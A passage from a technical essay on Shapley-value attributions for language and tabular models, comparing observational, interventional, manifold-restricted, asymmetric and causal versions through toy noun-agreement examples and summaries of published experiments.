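| Both | 1 |

"Prize" gets +0.375 and "today" gets −0.125. With "prize" as the first word, no second word could have changed the decision, but "today" still gets a score because it would matter if the first word were harmless.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature irrelevant to a particular prediction can outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can get a value of zero. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), gives equal weight to every way of filling in the missing features. This makes observational and interventional values identical, so switching to interventional values would not help.

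Whether this is a defect depends on what we mean by the words a model used. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of words that determine the prediction for a given text. In "prize today", that set contains only "prize". Shapley values instead average over many altered versions of the text. The paper treats both as valid accounts of the same prediction. If both are valid, the Dummy axiom is a minimum requirement for describing a model, but satisfying it does not guarantee that the scores match what a reader would call "used".

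### Proxies

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the disagreement over unused inputs the "indirect influence debate". They place Adler and co-authors, who study how to audit models for hidden discrimination, on one side. A lender's model may ignore race but use postcodes, which largely reveal race in a segregated city. An auditor would then want race to get a score even though the model doesn't use it.

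The same property can also hide discrimination. *Shapley Explanations* recounts an example from Merrick and Taly, in which a removals company hires on gender alone, and gender is correlated with the ability to lift heavy loads. Suppose half the applicants are men, half can lift heavy loads, and the two traits go together in 90% of cases. These are Model A's proportions, so for a man who can lift, gender gets a credit of 0.3 and lifting ability gets 0.2. The company could cite the 0.2 as evidence that lifting ability counted, although it had no effect on the decision.

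If the company hires on lifting alone, the two observational scores swap. Gender now gets 0.2, a correct sign to the auditor that the model indirectly favours men. The interventional score for gender is 0.5 under the first policy and 0 under the second, so the auditor can tell directly which policy the company follows, but not that the second indirectly favours men.

An auditor can measure that effect without Shapley values. Under the lifting policy, the model accepts 90% of men and 10% of women. Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires these rates to be equal. Raskutti and colleagues classify it as a requirement of marginal irrelevance, which we can check with a single comparison. The observational score of 0.2 for gender is harder to interpret than the two acceptance rates.

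The original version of TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, estimates observational Shapley values from the number of training examples that reach each branch. Kumar and colleagues point out that the trees hold no information about variables they don't use. An auditor who chose this method to find a proxy for race could therefore see a score of zero for race even if the model uses one.

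### Faults on both sides

Kumar and colleagues don't recommend either version. They call the choice a catch-22, because interventional values rely on inputs unlike anything in the training data, while observational values require a separate account of how all the features are related. Observational values also depend on which features we include as players.

Their example is a feature that always equals another one. We get a similar case by changing Model A's sentence to "the keys near those cabinets". "Those" always agrees with "cabinets" in number, so the two words carry the same information about "keys". We assume that the nouns have the same probabilities as before and that Model A still uses only the first noun.

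| | "keys" | "cabinets" | "those" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational, two players | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Observational, three players | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Interventional, three players | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If "those" is counted as a player, the two unused words together get more than half of the observational credit. "Keys" adds 0.5 if it is added first and only 0.1 otherwise, and with more players it is first less often. With enough redundant words, the score of "keys", the only word the model uses, would fall to little more than 0.1. Adding unused words never changes the other words' interventional scores.

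The same dependence explains an odd result in Sundararajan and Najmi, who report that observational values fail linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the scores. The apparent failure comes from changing the players. Using the earlier data, they explain $y^2$ with $y$ as the only player, $x$ with $x$ as the only player, and the sum with both. If both features are players throughout, each gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, and the total of 13.25 equals its score for the sum.

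Kumar and colleagues mention a remedy for redundant features that averages only over feature orders in which causes come before effects. This remedy gives up the symmetry axiom. They consider it a serious limitation that the scores depend on how much the analyst knows about which features cause which.

Some other criticisms of Shapley explanations apply equally to the observational and interventional versions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. Another example is a model with a single input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean zero and variance one. At $x=1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input gets +2. A person with this score might try to raise $x$ further, but the output is already at its maximum and any change would lower it. A method can therefore satisfy the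 Dummy axiom and still give scores that don't show how to raise the output.

### The experiments of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues reply that each version suits a different purpose, so having two is not a flaw. They support this with linear models, where they can calculate both kinds of score.

In the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ from the previous section, observational credit moves from $x_3$ to $x_2$ as their correlation rises, until both get 2.5 at perfect correlation. If all three variables are correlated, their scores each approach 2 as the correlations approach 1. Stronger correlation also made the observational estimates converge more slowly.

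In the next test, Chen and colleagues used survey records of 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Although the model did not use body mass index, they included it as a fifth feature in the explanation. Its interventional score was zero, while its observational score was nonzero because it is correlated with the model's inputs, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggest that observational scores could help detect a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature, but admit that simpler tools such as correlation analysis can also find proxies.

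#### Loans

To support interventional values, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then changed up to ten features to their averages in that order. With a good ranking, the predicted risk should fall quickly. Following the interventional rankings lowered the log-odds of default far more than following the observational ones, which included some features with little or no effect.

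This test has the same weakness as those of Janzing and colleagues. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly the size of the feature's interventional score. The interventional ranking therefore puts the largest changes first by construction. The experiment does show that an applicant can lose a lot by following the observational ranking. It is weaker evidence about real applicants, who can't change their age to the average and whose savings may rise with their income.

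#### Genes

Scientific discovery is the opposite case, because the model is only a means of learning about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Both the observational and interventional rankings found more of the genes that determined the response than a random ranking, which would find about four of these genes in every hundred. The observational ranking found more of them than the interventional one at every position in the list.

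Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. If it drops a gene that affects the outcome and keeps a correlated neighbour, interventional Shapley values give the dropped gene no credit, but observational values give it some because of its correlation with the neighbour.

Spreading credit in this way can also raise the ranking of genes that have no effect. *MinShap* (2026) shows the general problem with a chain in which one feature influences a second, the second a third, and the third the outcome. The first two features add nothing to a prediction that already uses the third, but they can still get positive Shapley values because they are informative in coalitions without it. The paper concludes that ranking features by Shapley value can't in general recover the best set of features. Spreading credit did help in the gene experiment,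 but that was one simulation, with a simple additive mechanism and a model known to drop correlated genes.

Chen and colleagues then replaced lasso with elastic net, a form of regression that tends to share weight among correlated features. The elastic net's interventional scores recovered more true genes than the lasso's and did about as well as the observational approach. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

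The benefit in the gene experiment therefore came from spreading credit among correlated genes, which either the model or the explanation can do. A scientist who chooses the model can pick one that spreads credit and then explain it with interventional scores, but someone studying a language model that a company has already trained doesn't have that choice.

### Does the choice depend on the application?

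Chen and colleagues conclude that whether an ignored word should get credit depends on the application. They distinguish explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. Loan applicants need an explanation that is true to the model, while a biologist needs one that is true to the data. Chen and colleagues add that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

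We agree that the two versions serve different purposes, but both labels are too strong. The formula for observational scores uses the model's outputs but not the real outcome. If a model gave the same output for every sentence, every word would score zero, no matter how much the words revealed about the real outcome. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes the purpose of observational scores more accurately, as finding which features carry information about the prediction under the distribution that generated the data.

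Interventional scores also depend on the data. "Keys" gets 0.5 for Model A because half of the nouns in that position are plural. If 90% were plural, it would get 0.1 for the same model. But a word that the model never uses always gets an interventional score of zero.

The application is also too broad to determine which version to use. For the same lending model, a rejected applicant may ask what would have changed the decision, while a regulator may ask whether the model indirectly disadvantages a group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that papers presenting Shapley attributions name the version they used. We would also have them state the question the scores are meant to answer. For "the keys near the cabinets", the interventional score of zero correctly shows that changing "cabinets" would never change Model A's verb. If we want to know how well "cabinets" alone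 predicts the verb, we can use the 0.9 and 0.5 from the observational value function, which we cannot recover from the Shapley score of 0.2.

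## Whether it matters that the altered text is unnatural

The main argument for observational explanations is that interventional ones run the model on text that nobody would write. Suppose all five words of "the keys near the cabinets" are players and we want the value of "keys" alone. If we draw the other four words independently, according to their overall frequency, we might get "of keys to a was" or "and keys the in that". If we draw them conditional on "keys", we might get "her keys were still missing".

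Strings like the first two make up a large part of any interventional calculation. In a random order of arrival, a word is equally likely to have any number of the others before it, from none to all, so on average about half of the words the model reads are random. Training fits a model's outputs only on real text, so its output for "of keys to a was" may depend on accidents of the network's design and starting weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

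The two nouns show how arbitrary the scores can become. Suppose that in the training texts the nouns always match in number, and half of the pairs are plural. A model that makes no mistakes on these texts outputs 1 for two plural nouns and 0 for two singular ones. Training leaves the outputs for mixed sentences open, so let them be $c$ for "the keys near the cabinet" and $d$ for "the key near the cabinets". If we draw missing nouns jointly, the interventional scores for "the keys near the cabinets" are

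$$\phi_{\text{keys}}=0.25+\frac{c-d}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{cabinets}}=0.25-\frac{c-d}{4}$$

Model A, which copies the first noun, has $c=1$ and $d=0$, so its interventional scores are 0.5 and 0. A model that copies the second noun has $c=0$ and $d=1$, so its scores are 0 and 0.5. Both models are perfect on the training texts. If the payoff were unbounded, as with log-odds, $c$ and $d$ could be any numbers, and so could the scores. The observational scores are always 0.25 each, because the observational draw never produces a mixed sentence.

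Text may be more prone to this problem than images. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, points out that a slightly altered image is still plausible, whereas real texts are isolated points in embedding space, surrounded only by meaningless inputs. He also warns that a model may treat broken grammar as a cue. For example, an essay-grading model might lower the grade because removing a word made a sentence ungrammatical, and the explanation would attribute the change to the missing word.

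*Noiser* (2025), an attribution method for large language models, tries to avoid the problem by adding noise to the embeddings, in amounts small enough to preserve the prediction. This may make the input less strange, but by Harbecke's argument it is still unnatural, because even a slightly altered embedding matches no real text.

### The data manifold

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) developed the argument in detail and tested it. They call observational values "on-manifold" and interventional values "off-manifold", the data manifold being the region of possible inputs where real data lie. They describe off-manifold values as a case of garbage in, garbage out.

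In their clearest test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 numerical features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest scores. With very little noise, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two-thirds were. Observational explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

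The errors arise because mixing two normal points can create an outlier. If some features come from a point with readings near 0 and the rest from one with readings near 1, the mixture looks abnormal even though neither original did. Model B, which checks whether two nouns match, had the same problem when only one noun was present.

However, the test suits the observational version unusually well. An outlier detector is designed to flag unnatural combinations, so mixed inputs affect it more than they would affect many other models. The forest also correctly flagged these inputs. The "correct" explanation comes from how Frye and colleagues generated the data, not from how the forest works.

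They also found that, in the interventional calculation, a network that recognises handwritten digits could make sensible predictions only when nearly all the pixels were present. If a language model likewise can't make sensible predictions until most of a prompt's words are in place, each word's score will depend mainly on the orders in which it is added late. The explanation then has much the same weakness as leave-one-out.

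Observational values avoid this. Frye and colleagues show that these values also have a clear meaning when the model is perfect, because the value of a coalition is then the true probability of the outcome given the inputs present. For a language model, this would be the probability that "Paris" comes next given only some of the words in the prompt.

They checked the idea on survey data, using a random forest that predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 more forests, one for each coalition, and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's observational scores, averaged over the data, which supports reading observational scores as measures of predictive information.

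None of these tests used text. In most of them, the researchers had to estimate the observational values, using either a generative model that fills in missing inputs or a second network trained to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. The second network was more accurate on all four datasets where they compared the two. But, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, any such extra model needs checking too. A poor one can bring unnatural text back into an observational explanation.

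### Models that behave differently on altered inputs

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. (LIME is another method that explains predictions by altering inputs.) The paper's classifier first checks whether an input looks real. It uses a sensitive feature such as race to classify inputs that do, and a harmless feature to classify the rest. An explanation built from altered inputs mostly measures the harmless behaviour, so race can be missing from the list of important features even though it determines every real decision.

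The same gap can exist in a model that nobody designed to mislead explanations. A chatbot might treat "of keys to a was" as a typing error and ask what the user meant. The interventional scores would then partly reflect how the chatbot handles typing errors.

Frye and colleagues report a related result that is harder to interpret. They trained a network on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further, penalizing it if its output changed when a person's recorded sex was changed. The new network was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the original for over 98.5% of people. Its interventional score for sex fell to zero, but its observational scores stayed similar to the original's.

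They describe this as hiding the model's dependence on sex. But the training penalised direct use of that input, and the network presumably came to rely more on other features correlated with it. A score of zero correctly indicates that changing the recorded sex would no longer affect the output. The result is therefore mainly relevant to the disagreement about proxies, and is weaker evidence that unnatural inputs distort explanations.

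### What readers expect a score to mean

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject one common form of the argument. It holds that when a model does worse on altered text, we can't tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the text caused the drop. They reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because changing the words changed its output, and a model that had learned to handle the altered text would be a different model.

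Hase and colleagues object that readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's output also depends on its random starting weights and on settings chosen by the developer. They call this mismatch "social misalignment", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for "good", we replace the word with a mask token and subtract the new output from the old one. The classifier never saw a mask token on its own in training, so it had no way to learn what to output for one, yet every explanation depends on that output. The example uses a baseline explanation, but the objection applies equally to replacing the word with random words.

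One study trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, to classify film-review sentences and to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. It then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five removal methods, to measure how much the altered text disrupted the classifiers. Accuracy fell least when mask tokens replaced the removed tokens or when the model was stopped from attending to their positions. With BERT on film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than using mask tokens.

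Surprisingly, filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. This result suggests a problem with Hase and colleagues' use of accuracy as a sign of how familiar an input is, because a fluent replacement can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

#### Training on incomplete text

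To make incomplete text familiar to the models, they add a copy of each training example that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the same correct label. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete text, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

Retraining also changed how much removing words appeared to matter. One standard test of an explanation measures how far the model's confidence falls when we remove the words it ranks as important. For explanations found by random search, this fall was up to 24 points smaller in the retrained models. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. Some of the fall that had been credited to the words' importance was therefore probably a reaction to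 the strange text.

The remedy also brings baseline explanations closer to observational ones. A model trained to predict the label from the remaining words should learn the probability of the label given those words, which is the observational value for a perfect model. If we retrained Model A on incomplete sentences, it would learn to output 0.9 when given only "cabinets". A mask-token explanation would then give "cabinets" a score of 0.2, as the observational explanation did. But the score would now satisfy the Dummy axiom, because the retrained model uses "cabinets" when "keys" is missing.

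Retraining is a good option for someone who is building a classifier and wants to be able to explain it, but it doesn't help explain a finished model, because the retrained model may use the words differently. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that retraining removes all influence of the random starting weights.

### What odd inputs can reveal

A defender of interventional explanations can reply that unnatural inputs are useful because they show what the network computes. If the nouns in the training texts always match, only a sentence with mismatched nouns can distinguish Model A from the model that copies the second noun. Only the interventional scores differ between the two models.

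Frye and colleagues count it as an advantage that observational values are the same for any two models that agree on the data. But two such models can still produce different verbs after "the keys near the cabinet" if the data contain no phrases like it. Filling gaps only with natural text hides any behaviour that doesn't appear on the data, including behaviour that matters when the model is used on new kinds of text.

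This reply is convincing for "the keys near the cabinet", which is good English even if it never occurs in the data, but much less so for "of keys to a was". The model's output for that string is also a fact about the network, but hardly one that a reader of the explanation wants to know. The Shapley value averages it with many other outputs, so the reader can't tell which strings produced the score. Running the model on a few mixed sentences and looking at the verbs is a simpler way to find out which noun controls the verb.

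Random filling is also unlikely to reveal rare hidden behaviour. A model might misbehave only after one particular five-word phrase. Random draws will almost never produce that phrase, so an interventional explanation would miss the problem, as an observational one would.

### Whether large language models cope with odd text

Another reply is that large language models are trained on so much irregular text that random words are no longer unfamiliar to them. Their training data do contain some irregular text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) calls garbled text inevitable in data collected from the web. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) mentions unregulated web content and random sequences such as hash codes as sources of noise.

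The noise in both papers was added for the experiments, however, and the 2026 paper says that collecting enough real noise was computationally infeasible. The experiments therefore don't show how much garbled text an ordinary model sees. Even if a model does see such text, the exposure may not help much. The next token in a random string is unpredictable, so a model trained on such strings learns mainly that it can't predict them. This doesn't show that its output for a half-random sentence about keys is meaningful.

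*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that models kept solving problems as words were deleted from the descriptions, and performance collapsed only after at least 80% of the words were gone. Reversing the meaning of parts of the description did far more harm, with success rates below 30% for most models after ten such changes. Interventional filling replaces words with new ones that may introduce wrong meanings, so tolerance of deletion doesn't show that models will tolerate filling.

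A correct answer to a damaged question is also weak evidence that the model understood it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models and several smaller ones on altered inputs, for example with all nouns removed or the words shuffled. They found no link between a model's exposure to a benchmark in training and its robustness to such changes. They argue that robustness on familiar benchmarks comes from shortcuts in the datasets, such as function words that give away the answer.

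*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of unreadable text. One kind contained the original words in random order with special characters between them. The other consisted of strings, found by a search algorithm, that look like nonsense to people but from which models can recover the original meaning. The table shows the average accuracy on ordinary questions about the text for five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

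| Text given to the model | Questions about invented facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Strings found by search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |

The strings found by search show that models can extract meaning from very unnatural text. But interventional filling does not search for strings that preserve meaning, so shuffling, in the last row, is the closer comparison. It is still imperfect, because shuffling keeps all the words but moves them, while interventional filling keeps some words in place and replaces the rest.

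These models are now old, and newer ones may cope better. But *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points, even in the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models. These changes barely alter the meaning, so the losses come mostly from the form of the text.

The reply is therefore only partly right. Large language models often find the answer in damaged text, especially if the important words remain. But a Shapley value averages differences between outputs, and those differences can reflect the form of the text as well as the added word.

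### Keeping only the natural strings

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws missing inputs without regard to the present ones, as in the interventional version, but ignores any result that falls outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v_{\text{man}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]$$

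One way to choose $Z$ is to include every input whose probability is above a cut-off. Another is to train a classifier to tell real inputs from altered ones. The model's behavior outside $Z$ cannot affect the scores, and if two models differ by at most 0.01 inside $Z$, their values for any coalition also differ by at most 0.01. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among methods that average over replacements and have this protection, theirs stays as close as possible to the interventional distribution.

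In Taufiq and colleagues' first test, two features had a correlation of 0.85, and the outcome depended on only one of them. For the correct model, interventional values always ranked the right feature higher. ManifoldShap ranked the wrong one higher for 4% of the data points, and observational values did so for more than 30%. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model only outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional values ranked the wrong feature higher for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

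They also repeated the test of Slack and colleagues on court records and crime statistics. The classifier used race on realistic inputs and two invented features, correlated with race, on all others. Both interventional and observational values ranked an invented feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most data points and never ranked an invented feature first. But the classifier used the invented features only outside $Z$, the same region that ManifoldShap used. ManifoldShap therefore excluded the inputs that would have distorted its rankings, whereas an auditor would have to guess where $Z$ ends.

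With Model A, the choice of region can completely change the scores. We return to the original probabilities of 0.45 for each matching pair and 0.05 for each mixed pair.

| Version | "keys" | "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, cut-off below 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, cut-off between 0.05 and 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Observational | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A low cut-off keeps all four pairs, so the explanation is the same as the interventional one. A higher cut-off excludes the mixed pairs. If "cabinets" is present, the missing noun must then be plural, so "cabinets" is enough to predict the answer with certainty. It gets half of the credit even though Model A ignores it, more than it gets in the observational explanation.

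Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method is guaranteed to give features the model ignores a score of zero only if the values allowed for one feature don't depend on the values of the others. Text can hardly ever meet this condition, because whether a word is natural in a sentence depends on the words around it.

They also report that the scores become less accurate when realistic inputs make up only a small part of all possible inputs, as is normal for text. If only "keys" is present and one random word in a hundred fits each of the four gaps, only one draw in 100 million gives a natural sentence, so simple sampling would discard almost every draw. Letting a language model write natural sentences around "keys" would be far more efficient, but the replacements would then depend on the words present, as in the observational version.

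## What word order and recurrence change

An observational explanation runs a model only on natural text. A language model's output is a prediction about natural text, so as the model becomes more accurate, its observational scores describe the language more and the network less.

### A result for next-token probabilities

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a possible next token and $p$ the true probabilities in the language the prompts come from. Suppose the model is perfect, so that $f(x)=p(y\mid x)$ for every prompt that can occur. The observational value of a coalition is then

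$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\sum_z p(X_{\bar S}=z\mid X_S=x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,z)=p(y\mid x_S)$$

The last step applies the law of total probability. We multiply the probability of each way of filling the gaps by the probability that $y$ follows it, then add up the results. The sum is the probability that $y$ comes next when we know only the tokens in $S$.

Model A copies the number of the first noun, so it makes no errors in a language whose verbs always agree with the first noun. Its observational value for "cabinets" alone is 0.9 because 90% of phrases of the form "the … near the cabinets" take a plural verb in that language. We could get this figure by counting phrases, without running the model.

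Shapley scores are weighted sums of these values, so they too depend only on the language. An LSTM and a transformer that both predict perfectly get the same observational scores for every prompt, even if one tracks grammar and the other has memorised phrases.

Shapley scores are additive, so a real model's scores are the scores of a perfect model plus the scores of the error $f-p$. If the model's probability is never off by more than 0.01 on natural text, each $v(S)$ is off by at most 0.01 and each Shapley score by at most 0.02. Everything specific to the model is in these small differences, which are hard to see unless we also compute the perfect model's scores, which reflect only the language.

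Another version of the result holds exactly for any language model. A language model can generate texts by sampling one token after another, so it defines a distribution of texts. If we fill the gaps from that distribution, $v_{\text{obs}}(S)$ is the probability that $y$ comes next in text the model generates, given the tokens in $S$. The scores then describe the language of that generated text.

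The result fails for log-probabilities, which many explanations use as the payoff. Suppose the true probability of a plural verb is 0.99 after a plural first noun and 0.01 after a singular one, and the model has learned this. With only "cabinets" present, the average probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. The average log-probability is about −0.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63. The few fillings that make a plural verb very unlikely lower the average logarithm far more than the average probability. A perfect model's scores still depend only on the language, but $v(S)$ is no longer the log-probability of $y$ given $S$. To get that log-probability, we have to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

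Interventional values don't have this meaning, even when the payoff is a probability. For example, Model A's interventional value for "cabinets" is 0.5, although the true probability of a plural verb is 0.9. Interventional scores also depend on the model's output for strings that never occur, so they can differ between two perfect models.

### Adding tokens in time order

A reader meets "keys" before "cabinets", and so does a recurrent network. The Shapley value nevertheless gives equal weight to the order in which "cabinets" arrives first. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow unequal weights. If $\pi$ is an order of arrival and $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in it, the asymmetric Shapley value is

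$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\bigl(v(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(P_\pi(i))\bigr)$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Any other weights preserve efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but generally not symmetry. Frye and colleagues consider symmetry too strict when one input determines another, because we may want to give the credit to the cause instead of splitting it with the effect. They use the observational value function.

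For text, we can put all the weight on the order in which the tokens appear. Only the tokens before position $t$ are then present when token $t$ arrives, so its score is

$$\phi_t=E[f(X)\mid x_1,\dots,x_t]-E[f(X)\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}]$$

Each token's attribution is the change in the expected output when that token is added. A prompt of $n$ tokens requires $n+1$ expected outputs instead of $2^n$. The missing tokens always come after the present ones, so an ordinary language model can fill them in by continuing the text.

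Adding words only in time order can change the sign of a score. In the film review "not good", the word "good" had a Shapley value of +0.15, averaged over both orders of adding the words. In time order, "good" is always added after "not", and the scores are −0.2 for "not" and −0.1 for "good".

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) show how giving up symmetry can distort an explanation, using a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. If we declare that one input precedes the other, the earlier input gets 0 and the later one ½, although neither the data nor the network has changed. In text, a word that matters only in combination with a later word would likewise get a value of 0.

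#### The seizure experiment

Frye and colleagues tested time order on one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 steps. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a recording shows either a seizure throughout or none at all. The researchers trained an LSTM to tell the two apart with 98.3% accuracy and averaged its attributions over the data.

The asymmetric scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. However, the asymmetric values were also observational and the ordinary ones interventional, so the difference may not be due to asymmetry alone.

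Separate classifiers, each trained on the recordings only up to a given step, had accuracies that closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores. This is good evidence that the first 25 steps contain nearly all the information about whether a seizure is under way.

The asymmetric scores don't show that the LSTM relies on the first 25 steps. The earlier argument about next tokens applies to any accurate classifier, so the expected output after 25 steps is close to the true probability of a seizure given those steps. An equally accurate LSTM that used only the last 25 steps would get almost the same asymmetric scores.

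#### The reverse order

The weights can also favour the reverse order, in which effects are added before their causes. Frye and colleagues use this to look for discrimination in simulated university admissions. In one data set, the university admits more men only because women mostly apply to the more competitive department. When department is added before gender, gender gets a score of nearly zero. In another data set, men also benefit from unrecorded referrals, and gender keeps a nonzero score even when department is added first.

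For text, the reverse order measures what distant words add once we know the recent ones. In this order, Model A's scores are 0.1 for "keys" and 0.4 for "cabinets", compared with 0.5 and 0 in time order.

### Letting early words change later ones

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead. Their causal Shapley values use

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

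Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operator to the model's inputs, which gives the interventional value. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the real world, where changing a cause also changes its effects.

If we assume that each token depends only on earlier ones, we can calculate the interventional value by going through the text from left to right, keeping each present token and drawing each missing one from its distribution given everything before it. Setting a token therefore affects the missing tokens after it but not those before it. An observational draw would also condition on the present tokens that come later.

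To compare the versions, we return to the model that copies the second noun instead of the first, and call it Model C. It wrongly matches the verb to the nearest noun. We assume that the first noun causes the second, with the same probabilities as before.

| Nouns present | Model A, causal value | Model C, causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "keys" | 1 | 0.9 |
| "cabinets" | 0.5 | 1 |
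| Both | 1 | 1 |

For Model A, setting "cabinets" doesn't affect the first noun, which is still plural half the time. For Model C, setting "keys" makes the second noun plural in 90% of cases. The causal scores average over the two orders, while the asymmetric scores use only the order in which "keys" comes first.

| Version | Model A: "keys", "cabinets" | Model C: "keys", "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
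| Observational | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Asymmetric, time order | 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.1 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.3 |

Both the asymmetric and the causal versions give "cabinets" no credit in Model A, as the critics of observational values want. But both give credit to "keys" in Model C, even though the model does not use that word. These versions therefore break the Dummy axiom only when an unused word influences a later word that the model uses.

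The asymmetric scores would mislead someone checking whether Model C has learned grammar. "Keys" gets four-fifths of the credit, so the model appears to depend mostly on the correct noun. If the nouns always matched, Models A and C would both get asymmetric scores of 0.5 and 0. The causal scores would still differ, with 0.25 for each noun in Model C.

Causal values can distinguish the two models because they also use unnatural text. Setting "cabinets" still allows the first noun to be singular, which produces "the key near the cabinets" even if no such phrase ever occurs. With all five words as players, a language model might begin with "her dog was very", and we would then have to add "cabinets". The objection to unnatural text applies to causal values too, though less strongly, because every word we draw fits what comes before it.

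#### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also split each causal score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output when the word is added and the distribution of the missing words stays the same. The indirect part is the further change in output when that distribution shifts in response to the added word. In Model C, the 0.2 for "keys" is entirely indirect and the 0.3 for "cabinets" is entirely direct. The direct part is always zero for a word the model ignores, so reporting the two parts separately shows which words the model doesn't use.

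Their main experiment used a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the date and the weather. It predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and about 6,200 for one in December, both at about 13°C. Interventional scores attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. But 13°C is cold for October there and warm for December. The causal scores credited both season and temperature and differed between the two days, while the asymmetric scores credited mostly the season.

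Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation more natural and cite psychological theories of how people judge causes, but they leave testing whether it meets people's needs to future user studies. They add that asymmetric scores may be preferable when the order in time is clear, because people tend to blame the first cause in a chain of events.

#### Do early words cause later ones?

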